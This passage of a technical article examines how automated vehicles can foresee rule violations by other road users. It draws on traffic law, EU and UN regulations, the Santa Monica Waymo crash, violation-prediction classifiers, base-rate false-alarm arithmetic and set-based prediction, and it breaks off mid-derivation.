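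The values in the example are illustrative, and a real car couldn't accept a risk this high. If it kept going past every such group, it would hit someone about once every thousand passes. The example includes no oncoming traffic, which may make the sideways move look better than it is. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla collided with an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

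She concludes that no action is best under every measure, and that the method's advantage is that it makes the reasons for a choice explicit. A regulator could read the priorities, the risk measure and the limits, and object to any of them. That is harder with a planner that combines everything into a single number. But the probabilities have to come from a behavioural model, and the regulator could not easily check them.

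A predictor that leaves out rare violations would undermine all of these measures. With the erratic pedestrian missing from its list of cases, the planner would calculate a zero chance of hitting anyone if the car keeps going. Driving past at full speed would then be acceptable even under the worst-case measure, because it considers only the cases on the list.

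## What law and standards expect a vehicle to foresee

Someone has to decide which unlikely behaviour a planner must consider. Courts and legislators settled much of this for human drivers long before automated driving, starting from a rule that also favours normal behaviour.

### The principle of reliance

The principle of reliance allows a driver to assume that other people will follow the traffic rules until there are signs that they won't. A driver with a green light may enter an intersection without slowing down for every car on the cross street. But if one of those cars is clearly approaching too fast to stop, the driver has to brake.

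German courts developed the principle, which they call the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, case by case, and have limited it in several ways. Drivers who are breaking the rules themselves generally can't invoke it. Drivers also have to allow for common violations, so how often people break a rule matters legally. Where people cross midblock all day, a driver can't assume that nobody will, even if the law forbids crossing there.

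Section 11 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to give up their priority when the traffic situation demands it. Section 3 requires them to avoid causing any danger to children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake.

The courts generally apply that duty once a driver can see a child or has a specific reason to expect one, such as a school sign. A literal reading would force drivers to crawl past every parked car. The German Civil Code also generally exempts children under ten from liability for carelessly causing an accident with a motor vehicle.

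The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968), the treaty behind many national traffic codes, doesn't state the principle of reliance. Article 7 requires extra care towards vulnerable people, especially children, older people and disabled people. Under Article 13, drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see and "short of any foreseeable obstruction". So their duty to slow down for a child they can't see depends on whether that child is foreseeable.

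An engineer could turn the principle into a set of behaviours that starts with lawful ones and expands when someone shows signs of breaking a rule. The driver model by Schumann and colleagues works in a similar way. But the principle, like RSS, mainly determines who is to blame for a crash and doesn't prevent one.

The exceptions also depend on the vehicle recognising people and places. A vehicle that can't tell a child from an adult can apply a special rule for children only by treating everyone as a child. Prediction datasets contain very few children, so a developer would find it hard to show that the vehicle can reliably tell them from adults.

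### Limits taken from recorded traffic

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about the limits of other road users' movement, such as how fast they could go and how hard they could accelerate or brake. Developers have to find the values for these limits themselves.

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, derived values from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. They used a definition under which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The recordings cover almost three hours on weekdays and include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians and riders.

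For each situation, the method selects the movements that could bring another road user closer to the automated vehicle. Behind another car, the only one that matters is how hard that car brakes. The researchers' program treated each recorded car in turn as the automated vehicle, looked for four situations and set each limit at the most extreme value it found. Some of the results were:

| Situation | Cases | Limit |
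|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian alongside the car's path | 4,416 | Sideways speed 0.22 m/s |
| Cyclist alongside the car's path | 73 | Sideways speed 0 m/s |
| Car ahead | 328 | Braking 2.01 m/s² |
| Pedestrian walking ahead in the road | 3 | Braking 0.95 m/s² |
| Pedestrian crossing without a crosswalk | 1,464 | Speed 8.24 m/s, acceleration 6.45 m/s² |
| Cyclist crossing without a crosswalk | 173 | Speed 13.13 m/s, acceleration 2.36 m/s² |

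The limit of 2.01 m/s² for braking by a car ahead is dangerously low, presumably because nobody made an emergency stop during the recordings. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, the rear car had to keep a gap of 22 metres. With this limit, the required gap would fall to about 1 metre. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s², the rear car would hit it at about 16 km/h before starting to brake.

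The limit for pedestrians alongside the car is 0.22 m/s, at which someone 3 metres from the car's path would need about 14 seconds to reach it. This limit is flawed for a different reason. It covers only people whose path isn't expected to meet the car's, because the program counts crossing pedestrians separately. It therefore describes people who stayed out of the car's way, but a vehicle has to choose its speed before it's clear which pedestrians will do so. The limit of zero for cyclists can't be right either, because the same cyclists drifted sideways by up to 66 centimetres.

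Some limits may be too high. A pedestrian can run at 8.24 m/s, or almost 30 km/h, but this is unusual. An acceleration of 6.45 m/s² is about twice the estimate for Usain Bolt that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention, so a tracking error seems at least as likely as a sprint. A maximum depends on one extreme observation, so it is very sensitive to such errors.

Even clean data would leave a gap. If cases are independent and equally likely to produce the highest value, the chance that the next case exceeds the highest of $n$ earlier ones is

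$$P(\text{next case exceeds the limit}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The formula gives 1 in 329 for the 328 cars ahead, about 30 times the out-of-set rate of 1 in 10,000 used in the earlier example. It gives 1 in 4 for the three pedestrians walking ahead in the road, and Certad and colleagues warn that the limit for these pedestrians may not be representative. The formula applies only to more traffic of the same kind. On a faster road, or in an emergency, people will exceed the limits more often.

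A limit taken from recordings of ordinary traffic is therefore biased towards normal behaviour, much as a trained network is. Developers can partly correct this bias with crash data, emergency-braking tests and physical limits, but they then have to decide how far beyond the recorded behaviour to set the limit.

Two international standards help to organise that decision. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to make known hazards acceptably rare and search for unknown ones, so limits that fit all existing recordings are not enough. ISO 34502, which covers scenario-based testing, adds the question of whether a competent and careful driver could have prevented a foreseeable crash. A sudden swerve, for example, can be foreseeable but leave any driver too little time to respond.

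### What the European Union requires

European Union (EU) law sets detailed requirements for driverless vehicles, mainly in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation requires a vehicle to obey traffic rules and to cope with "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" by its occupants and other road users.

The regulation's examples of ordinary events that a vehicle may meet include pedestrians and cyclists crossing outside a crosswalk, which settles the question that the Tempe crash raised about relevant scenarios. The vehicle is expected to yield, slow down or stop. The examples also include an oncoming vehicle that strays towards the automated one. They do not include drivers who run red lights, but the list is only illustrative.

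For more dangerous situations, the regulation sets minimum requirements:

| What the other road user does | What the automated vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes as hard as it can, without another vehicle cutting in | Avoid a collision |
| Visible pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Visible cyclist crosses at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
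| Hidden pedestrian or cyclist crosses | Reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h |

These requirements depend on speed and visibility, not on whether the other person is acting legally. A child running at 4 m/s (14.4 km/h) moves almost three times as fast as the pedestrian in the table. The SUV in Tempe was travelling at about 72 km/h, so its speed alone would have put the crash outside the numerical requirement for visible pedestrians.

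Another requirement covers vehicles and cyclists that cut in. For an ordinary car, the values in the regulation correspond to

$$t_{\min} = \frac{v}{2b} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the difference in speed, $b = 6$ m/s² is the car's deceleration, $\rho = 0.1$ s is the delay before it brakes and $\tau = 0.3$ s is the time it needs to reach full braking. A car travelling 60 km/h faster than a vehicle cutting in must avoid a collision if at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact and the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

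The numbers are a minimum. Manufacturers must generate further scenarios to cover all reasonably foreseeable critical situations. The regulation defines critical situations to include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so manufacturers can't leave out a behaviour just because it is rare. The values they test also "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases", which directly addresses the weakness of the Aachen limits. But the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "reasonably foreseeable", so a manufacturer and an approval authority can still disagree about whether a running child counts.

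The regulation also assumes some good behaviour from other road users. When an automated vehicle turns or crosses in front of traffic that has priority, it may in some cases make that traffic slow down, but it must not require braking harder than 3 m/s². It may assume that the other driver reacts within 1.5 seconds. A driver travelling at 50 km/h who reacts in that time and brakes at 3 m/s² stops in 53 metres. A distracted driver who takes 3 seconds to react would need another 21 metres.

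For the remaining risk, the regulation suggests a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of driving, or one in ten million hours. Suppose a vehicle has ten encounters per hour, collides in 5% of those with behaviour outside its set and kills someone in 5% of those collisions. Even if nothing else ever goes wrong, it meets the target only if

$$10 \times P(\text{outside } B) \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \le 10^{-7}$$

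That allows at most four out-of-set cases per million encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 750,000 independent encounters with no such case, by the $3/n$ rule. The regulation lets manufacturers use other measures if they can justify them.

It also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists who are hidden from view. This requirement is the closest to a driver's duty to slow down near a school. In comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the text included no way to check whether vehicles complied with it. The final version allows authorities to test any performance requirement, but its numerical limits for pedestrians apply to the response to someone already crossing. ETSC also wanted regulators, not manufacturers, to set acceptable safety levels, but the final version leaves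 that choice to manufacturers, although an authority must still approve the vehicle.

The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, is stricter for cars that park themselves. They must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. The limits on pedestrian speed and the allowance for hidden people do not apply.

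Such a rule is realistic because the cars can drive slowly. They are limited to 30 km/h and must go slower where the surroundings require it. If a child can emerge 2 metres ahead, a car that needs a quarter of a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² can't exceed about 13 km/h if it is to stop in time. The manufacturer still decides how small a person the system must detect, and the safety distances depend on that choice.

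### The UN rules and the competent driver

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 set a more general standard. UN Regulation No. 185 covers vehicle approval under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is its counterpart for countries in a separate 1998 agreement. The draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver".

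The rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch. Whether a manufacturer must consider a particular violation will therefore often depend on whether a competent and careful driver would have expected it. This can bring the principle of reliance into the safety case, since competent drivers also expect others to stop at red lights.

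Draft guidance leaves manufacturers considerable freedom in applying the comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define this driver and allow for national differences. They could use a reference driver, a description of how competent drivers behave, or both, and neither approach would be presumed better. A manufacturer that compares its vehicle with recorded drivers would have to select and interpret the recordings appropriately.

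Allowing for national differences makes sense because violation rates vary so much between places, but it could also lower the standard expected of the vehicle. If drivers in one country rarely slow down for pedestrians at the kerb, a manufacturer could present that as local practice. An approval authority would therefore have to check that the drivers in the comparison were careful as well as typical.

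The rules also limit how cautious a vehicle can be, because it must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed wording clarifying that normal interaction is allowed, even if others have to adjust their speed. The proposal's examples include joining from a slip road and waiting to turn. A vehicle that stopped for every pedestrian on the pavement would presumably break this rule, but slowing down outside a school probably wouldn't.

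Regulators are still working out how to check compliance. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper of 30 September 2026 that identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessment. ETSC made a similar complaint about the EU draft. Japan has proposed a review of how the rules should apply to end-to-end systems, partly because outsiders can see little of how these systems reach decisions.

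The guidance may also be adopted after the regulation takes effect. According to the United Nations notice, Regulation No. 185 enters into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's earliest adoption date.

GTR No. 26 doesn't by itself bind manufacturers in the United States. Each country is expected to begin incorporating a GTR into its own rules, but it can decline and give its reasons, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

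### How a reference driver works

A reference driver is a simulated human, defined by how long they take to respond to a conflict and how hard they then brake or steer. If the reference driver would have avoided a crash that the automated vehicle didn't, the vehicle doesn't meet the standard.

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes a simple model of a human driver responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) within a further 0.6 seconds. If the vehicle cutting in is 60 km/h slower, this driver needs about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. The EU regulation requires an automated vehicle to avoid it with 1.64 seconds, so a vehicle that only matched the human model would fail.

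Waymo uses a more elaborate reference driver, called NIEON, who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the situation departs from what a driver would have expected, so it responds faster to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that gradually drifts over. Waymo fitted the model to human responses in real crashes and near-crashes.

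This comparison is demanding in one respect, because the modelled driver is fully attentive, while many real drivers are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. But a careful driver also chooses a suitable speed before anything happens. The comparison leaves out that benefit if the model takes over when the conflict starts and begins at the automated vehicle's speed.

### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reports that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

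If the figures are right, the car responded much better than the reference driver. Assuming both brake at 7 m/s², the car would need 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the reference driver would need 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The reference driver would therefore have started braking 2.3 metres later, which is only 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

Critics object that a careful driver would have been travelling more slowly beforehand. The comparison appears to give the reference driver the car's own speed of 17 mph, and the same braking figures show how much that matters. If the car took half a second to respond, the child appeared about 7.4 metres ahead. The results for different approach speeds are:

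| Driver | Response time | Highest speed that allows a stop within 7.4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 0.5 s | About 16 mph |
| Reference driver | 0.8 s | About 13 mph |

A human driver who approached at 13 mph could therefore have stopped before reaching the child, despite responding more slowly than the automated car. The automated car could also have stopped if it had been going only about 1 mph slower. These speeds barely change whether the car's response time was 0.2 seconds or a full second, but they depend on the assumed braking and on the speeds Waymo itself reported.

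In Waymo's defence, 17 mph is well below the usual 25 mph limit near Californian schools, and many attentive drivers go faster. Under the German rule, however, a nearby school could give a driver a specific reason to expect children, and the driver would then have to slow down and be ready to brake, even without seeing this child. The crash also fits the Vienna Convention's wording, since a child running out from behind a double-parked car near a school is about as foreseeable as a hidden pedestrian can be. Neither text applies in California or specifies a speed.

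The EU's numerical requirement can favour a car that was going too fast, because it judges the car only by how much it slows down. For a hidden pedestrian, a vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h (about 12.4 mph). The Waymo car, which approached at about 17 mph, would have met this only if it hit the child at less than about 4.6 mph, and the reported impact speed of "under 6 mph" is too imprecise to show whether it did. The reference driver, who slowed by only 3 mph, would have failed. Yet a car that approached at 40 km/h and hit the child at 20 km/h would have passed, even though its impact speed was more than twice the Waymo car's.

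Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations after the crash, which does not mean that either has found fault. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school where children were likely to be about. Waymo's estimate doesn't answer that question because it covers only what happened after the child appeared. The NTSB adopted its report on the Tempe crash 20 months after the event. At the same pace, it would reach its conclusions on Santa Monica in the autumn of 2027.

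## Predicting a violation before it happens

To apply the principle of reliance, a vehicle must notice signs that someone will break a rule. Software that recognises these signs before the breach gives the vehicle more time to respond. Waiting for the breach may be enough for speeding, which usually lasts a while. It is often too late when a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian steps off the kerb, as Gressenbuch and Althoff (2021) point out in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*. They proposed training a network to predict the breach directly.

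### How close a driver is to breaking a rule

Their method uses signal temporal logic, which gives each rule a number called its robustness. The number is negative when a driver is breaking the rule, and its size shows by how much. For a speed limit, robustness is the limit minus the driver's speed, so a car travelling at 30 m/s under a limit of 33 m/s has a robustness of 3 m/s. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) note in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that such a margin is useful for vague laws, such as the duty to keep a "sufficient" distance.

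Longer rules combine several numbers. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller number and "or" takes the larger. A rule of the form "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness $\rho$ is

$$\rho(A \Rightarrow B) = \max\{-\rho(A),\ \rho(B)\}$$

One traffic rule requires a driver who shares a lane with a vehicle ahead to keep a safe distance from it. A car that is 2 metres to the side of that lane and 10 metres too close to the vehicle in it is not breaking this rule. Gressenbuch and Althoff make the two distances comparable by dividing sideways distances by 20 metres and distances along the road by 200 metres. The condition "shares a lane" then scores −0.1 and "keeps a safe distance" scores −0.05, so the rule as a whole scores 0.1. As the car drifts towards the lane, the rule's score falls to zero and then turns negative, whereas a yes-or-no check would change only when the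 car entered the lane.

The researchers took three rules for German motorways from Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, who had derived them from traffic law and court decisions in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, and modified the one on braking. Maierhofer and colleagues had written the rules for the automated vehicle's own driving, whereas Gressenbuch and Althoff applied them to everyone else:

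- Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with 3 seconds to restore it after someone cuts in.
- Don't brake harder than 2 m/s² unless the vehicle ahead is too close or is itself braking abruptly.
- Keep to the speed limit, including the lower limit for trucks.

### The motorway experiment

The network receives 1.6 seconds of robustness values and vehicle movements. For each fifth of a second over the next 4 seconds, it predicts whether the driver will be in violation. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained and tested it on highD, a set of 110,000 vehicle tracks that drones recorded on six stretches of German motorway. Some violations were very rare, so they discarded compliant examples from the training data until violations made up 40% of it.

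They compared this with a two-step approach, in which one network predicts the vehicle's path and a program then checks the path against the rules. The score combined precision, $P$, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, $R$, the share of violations that the method catches:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

This score treats recall as twice as important as precision, since missing a violation is usually worse than a false alarm.

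| Rule | Share of time steps in breach | Direct prediction compared with checking a predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 11.47% | Better |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.02% | Better up to 2.4 seconds ahead, then worse |
| Speed limit | 36.65% | About equal |

Unnecessary braking was by far the hardest to predict, and the networks failed to recognise it more than about 2 seconds ahead. They had few examples of it to learn from, and a driver who brakes for no visible reason may give no sign beforehand.

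The comparison somewhat favours the direct method. Its networks output probabilities, so the researchers could choose the alarm threshold that gave the best score, while a single predicted path has no threshold to adjust. The test also counts every time step in which a vehicle breaks the rule, even if the driver was already breaking it when the network made its prediction. Since speeding tends to continue, a good score for that rule is weak evidence that the network can tell when a driver is about to start speeding. A more useful test would include only drivers who were still complying at the time of the prediction. It would also cover red lights and pedestrians, which motivated the method but don't appear in the motorway data.

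This was an early method, and much of the later work using the same logic concerns the automated vehicle's own compliance. In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) based robustness on what could happen next. They sampled 1,000 possible paths for the automated vehicle, each covering 1.5 seconds, and calculated how often a condition, such as sharing a lane, kept its current truth value. They then trained a model to estimate the result in less than 5 milliseconds. Sampling paths for other road users, however, would require a model of what they might do.

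*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict an automated vehicle's own rule violations beyond its planning horizon. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) covers repairing a planned path that would break a rule, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) covers planning when some violation is unavoidable. These methods can help an automated vehicle break fewer rules, but they don't predict violations by other road users.

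### Drivers who won't stop at a red light

Other researchers train a classifier to predict a single act. Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues did this for drivers at intersections in *Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data*, an early study from 2011. The most useful clue is whether the driver slows down, which limits how early a classifier can make a confident prediction.

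Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 m/s. A driver who plans to stop comfortably, at 3 m/s², starts braking 37.5 metres, or 2.5 seconds at that speed, before the line. Until then, a driver who will stop and one who won't may look identical. At 16 metres, or 1.1 seconds, the car can no longer stop before the line even by braking at 7 m/s². If the automated vehicle's path is 15 metres beyond the line, useful warning begins about 3.5 seconds before the other car gets there, and the violation becomes certain at 2.1 seconds. An automated vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop, as in the earlier example of a running child. At that speed it covers 23 metres in 1.7 seconds, so it has little time to spare if it waits for certainty.

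Real violations are scarce even in large trials. Komol, Elhenawy and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Drivers' Red-Light Running Behaviour in Connected Vehicle Environments*, used data from 355 cars that broadcast their speed and acceleration at 29 Australian intersections, and found only 40 cases of red-light running. To compensate, they retrained networks that had already learned to predict which way drivers would turn, using 1 to 4 seconds of movement before the car reached set distances from the stop line. They report high accuracy, but even if a classifier caught 36 of 40 violations, its true detection rate could be from about 76% to 97%.

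Earlier studies that Komol and colleagues review report accuracies between 77.3% and 97.9%. These figures mean little unless we know the share of violators in each test. In the corrected Waymo recordings, 2.9% of drivers run the light, so a program that always predicted a stop would be 97.1% accurate but miss every violator.

The few violations in such data are also mostly the less dangerous kind. *The Potential Safety Benefits of a V2X-Enabled Red Light Running ADAS* (Milligan, 2026) cites camera data in which 94.2% of red-light running happened within 2 seconds of the change to red. If the Australian drivers behaved similarly, only about two of the 40 entered later, when cross traffic was more likely to be moving.

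Milligan's paper appears on the website of Miovision, a traffic-technology company, and argues for a new driver-warning system, so its forecasts should be treated with caution. But it cites a useful analysis of 166 crashes involving red-light running. The driver apparently hadn't seen the signal in 16% of the crashes, but in four of the six severe ones, though six is a very small sample. Drivers who haven't seen the signal are probably easier to detect than those trying to beat the light, because they don't slow down at all.

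### Pedestrians about to cross

Pedestrian classifiers have more data and are easier to compare. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) follows a common benchmark in which a model uses about half a second of observation to predict whether a pedestrian will start crossing 1 to 2 seconds later. The model combines the pedestrian's past and predicted positions, the vehicle's speed, camera images and the positions of the nearby road, pavement and traffic.

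The table compares it with ADAPT, from *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026), and MFT, from *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025). MFT's precision is calculated from its other published scores.

| Model | Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE | 86% | 88% |
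| ADAPT | PIE | 84% | 81% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | JAAD | 65% | 82% |
| ADAPT | JAAD | 74% | 78% |
| MFT | JAAD | About 73% | 99% |

Most of these scores come from models trained and tested on the same dataset. When Landry and Akhloufi trained one version of TrajFusionNet+ on both datasets, its recall fell to 74% on PIE and 62% on JAAD. They had to leave out vehicle speed, which JAAD doesn't record as a number, but they suspect that models also adapt too closely to a single dataset. The same problem would affect a vehicle that drives in several cities.

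A warning of 1 to 2 seconds also leaves little time to respond. At 50 km/h, a car must start responding 1.7 seconds before it reaches the pedestrian's path, although the pedestrian may still be a few steps from the car's path after leaving the kerb. TrajFusionNet+ takes about 0.2 seconds to process its input on a consumer graphics card, and the car travels almost 3 metres in that time. *MTF-Net* (2026) evaluates its predictions at 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds ahead, which would show how much accuracy falls as warnings get longer.

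None of these models predicts violations specifically. They treat someone who starts to cross at a crosswalk the same as someone who steps out midblock. The difference hardly matters for avoiding a collision, but a high score doesn't show that a model is good at recognising unlawful crossings.

### Why most alarms are wrong

A detector that performs well in a test can still be wrong most of the time on the road, because violators are much rarer there. Suppose 1% of road users will commit a certain violation, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 road users, 100 will commit the violation, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

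$$\frac{90}{90+495} \approx 15\%$$

The result depends heavily on how common the violation is, even though the detector stays the same:

| Share of road users who commit the violation | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 2.9% | 35% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

Test sets are close to the top row. *ACIT* (2025) reports that JAAD has 495 pedestrians who cross and 2,291 who don't, so 18% cross. If about a fifth of the test cases are crossings, the precision and recall of TrajFusionNet+ on JAAD imply that it wrongly flags about 11% of the pedestrians who don't cross. With the same error rates on a street where 1% of pedestrians step out, about 7% of its alarms would be right. The real figure could be higher, because many people on a pavement are walking steadily along it and are easy to rule out.

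Developers can make this worse by preferring false alarms to missed crossings. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) calls this a common trade-off. On the harder of two datasets, its model catches 81% of crossings but wrongly flags 39% of the people who don't cross. If only 1% of people crossed, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

A vehicle also checks each person many times. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks will flag 40% of harmless people at least once. Successive checks use nearly the same images, so the real figure is lower, though still above 5%. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but leaves less time to react, as did the one-second braking delay in Uber's Tempe software.

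Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few violators. In the 1% example, even if the detector caught every violator, still only 17% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it caught 90% of violators, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of non-violators.

An alarm that is usually wrong is still informative. In the same example, an alarm raises the probability of a violation from 1% to 15%, while the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. A planner that weighs risks can use both probabilities.

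### Responses that are cheap enough

With 5.5 false alarms for every correct one, a response is worthwhile only if its benefit after a correct alarm is more than 5.5 times the harm it does after a false one. The benefit has to be measured against waiting for better evidence, since a vehicle can often still brake a moment later.

Easing off early passes this test in most traffic. A car that slows from 50 km/h at 1 m/s² for two seconds reaches 43 km/h, which cuts its stopping distance from 23.0 to 17.7 metres. If the alarm is false and the car speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about 0.3 seconds. Moving slightly away from a pedestrian can cause similarly little delay when the next lane is empty.

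Hard braking is far riskier because the car behind may not stop in time. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes as hard as it can, and another car with equally good brakes follows one second behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car needs 7 metres more stopping distance than it has, so it hits the first. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would receive 4,950 false alarms daily and could not brake hard for all of them. The vehicle should brake hard only when the person's movement confirms the danger, or when waiting any longer would make a likely collision unavoidable.

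Even gentle slowing can encourage pedestrians to step out. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a study of 319 jaywalkers in Nanjing, who were more likely to rush the decision to cross when vehicles slowed, stopped or swerved. Drivers may have slowed because those pedestrians were already rushing, so the study doesn't prove that slowing encouraged them. But slowing gently also made people more likely to step out in Wongpiromsarn's example, so a car that slows gently has to be ready to stop.

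Komol and colleagues describe traffic signal systems that keep the light red in every direction when they predict that a driver will run it. A false alarm briefly delays the waiting traffic. One such system, which tracks approaching cars by radar from up to 150 metres away, could reduce crashes from red-light running by about a third. It can't help once the cross traffic has a green light, so it doesn't stop crashes caused by drivers who enter long after their own light turns red.

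### Unusual movement

An anomaly detector learns what normal movement looks like and flags departures from it, so unlike a classifier, it doesn't need a developer to choose in advance which acts to look for. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) trains a network to predict how vehicles move and scores each scene by how wrong the prediction is. Its data are 28,982 five-second scenes from a US motorway. The flagged scenes fell into groups such as unstable following, sudden braking and abrupt lane changes.

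What the detector can find still depends on the choice of data. Before training, the researchers removed every scene in which a vehicle stood still throughout. This excluded uninformative recordings, but it would also exclude recordings of a broken-down car in a live lane, one of the more dangerous anomalies on a motorway.

Nobody can yet say which detector is best. *Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Vehicle Perception Systems under Imperfect Communication* (2025) notes that anomalous paths are difficult to define and that its researchers knew of no benchmark for the task. They built a simulated dataset in which 25% of the paths are anomalous. Such paths are much rarer on real roads, so a detector that scored well on the dataset would still face the same base-rate problem there.

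Detectors that rely on prediction error also warn late, because the error can be measured only after the person has moved. If an oncoming car starts drifting sideways at 1 m/s towards a lane 2 metres away, and the detector raises an alarm once the car is 1 metre from its predicted position, the alarm comes after one second, which is half the available time. A lower threshold would give an earlier alarm but would also flag more drivers who are only wandering within their lane.

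Unusual behaviour also differs from dangerous behaviour, as the SAIL results suggest, and common violations may not look unusual. Where most people walk outside the crosswalk, a detector trained on local traffic will treat that as normal. It will also miss a driver who runs a red light at a steady speed unless it uses the state of the traffic light.

The main limitation of an anomaly score is that it doesn't predict what the road user will do next. Two cyclists who are each 1.5 metres from where the model expected them get the same score, even if one has swerved into the vehicle's path and the other has turned away from it. A red-light classifier gives the planner more information about where the car will go, because a car that doesn't stop will probably continue along its lane. An anomaly alarm indicates only that the usual prediction for this person has failed, so the planner needs another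 model to estimate where the person could go.

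## Predicting every possible movement, and dropping rules once they are broken

Set-based prediction is one way to estimate where a person could go after an anomaly alarm. It calculates a reachable set, which contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time if they keep to stated traffic rules and limits on speed and acceleration. It doesn't estimate how likely each position is. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (2016), argue that probabilities can show how risky a manoeuvre is but can't prove that it avoids a collision. A car that stays outside the whole reachable set won't collide with the person, as long as the person keeps to those rules and limits.

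Like RSS, set-based prediction gives a conditional guarantee, but the software can widen the set of behaviours it considers while the car is driving. CommonRoad's prediction tool, *SPOT*, starts by assuming that everyone obeys the traffic rules. As soon as it detects a violation, it removes assumptions for that road user only. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (2018), by Koschi, Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, develops the method for pedestrians.

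### Limits on speed and acceleration

The method treats a pedestrian as a point that can accelerate in any direction by up to $a_{\max}$ and move no faster than $v_{\max}$. The defaults are 0.6 m/s² and 2 m/s, roughly the speed at which people change from walking to running. If the pedestrian is at position $\mathbf s_0$ with velocity $\mathbf v_0$, the acceleration limit alone allows these positions after time $t$:

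$$\mathbf s_0 + \mathbf v_0 t + \mathbf d,\qquad \lVert\mathbf d\rVert \le \tfrac12 a_{\max}t^2$$

This is a disc that moves at the pedestrian's current velocity while its radius grows. The pedestrian could reach top speed at

$$t_v = \frac{v_{\max}-\lVert\mathbf v_0\rVert}{a_{\max}}$$

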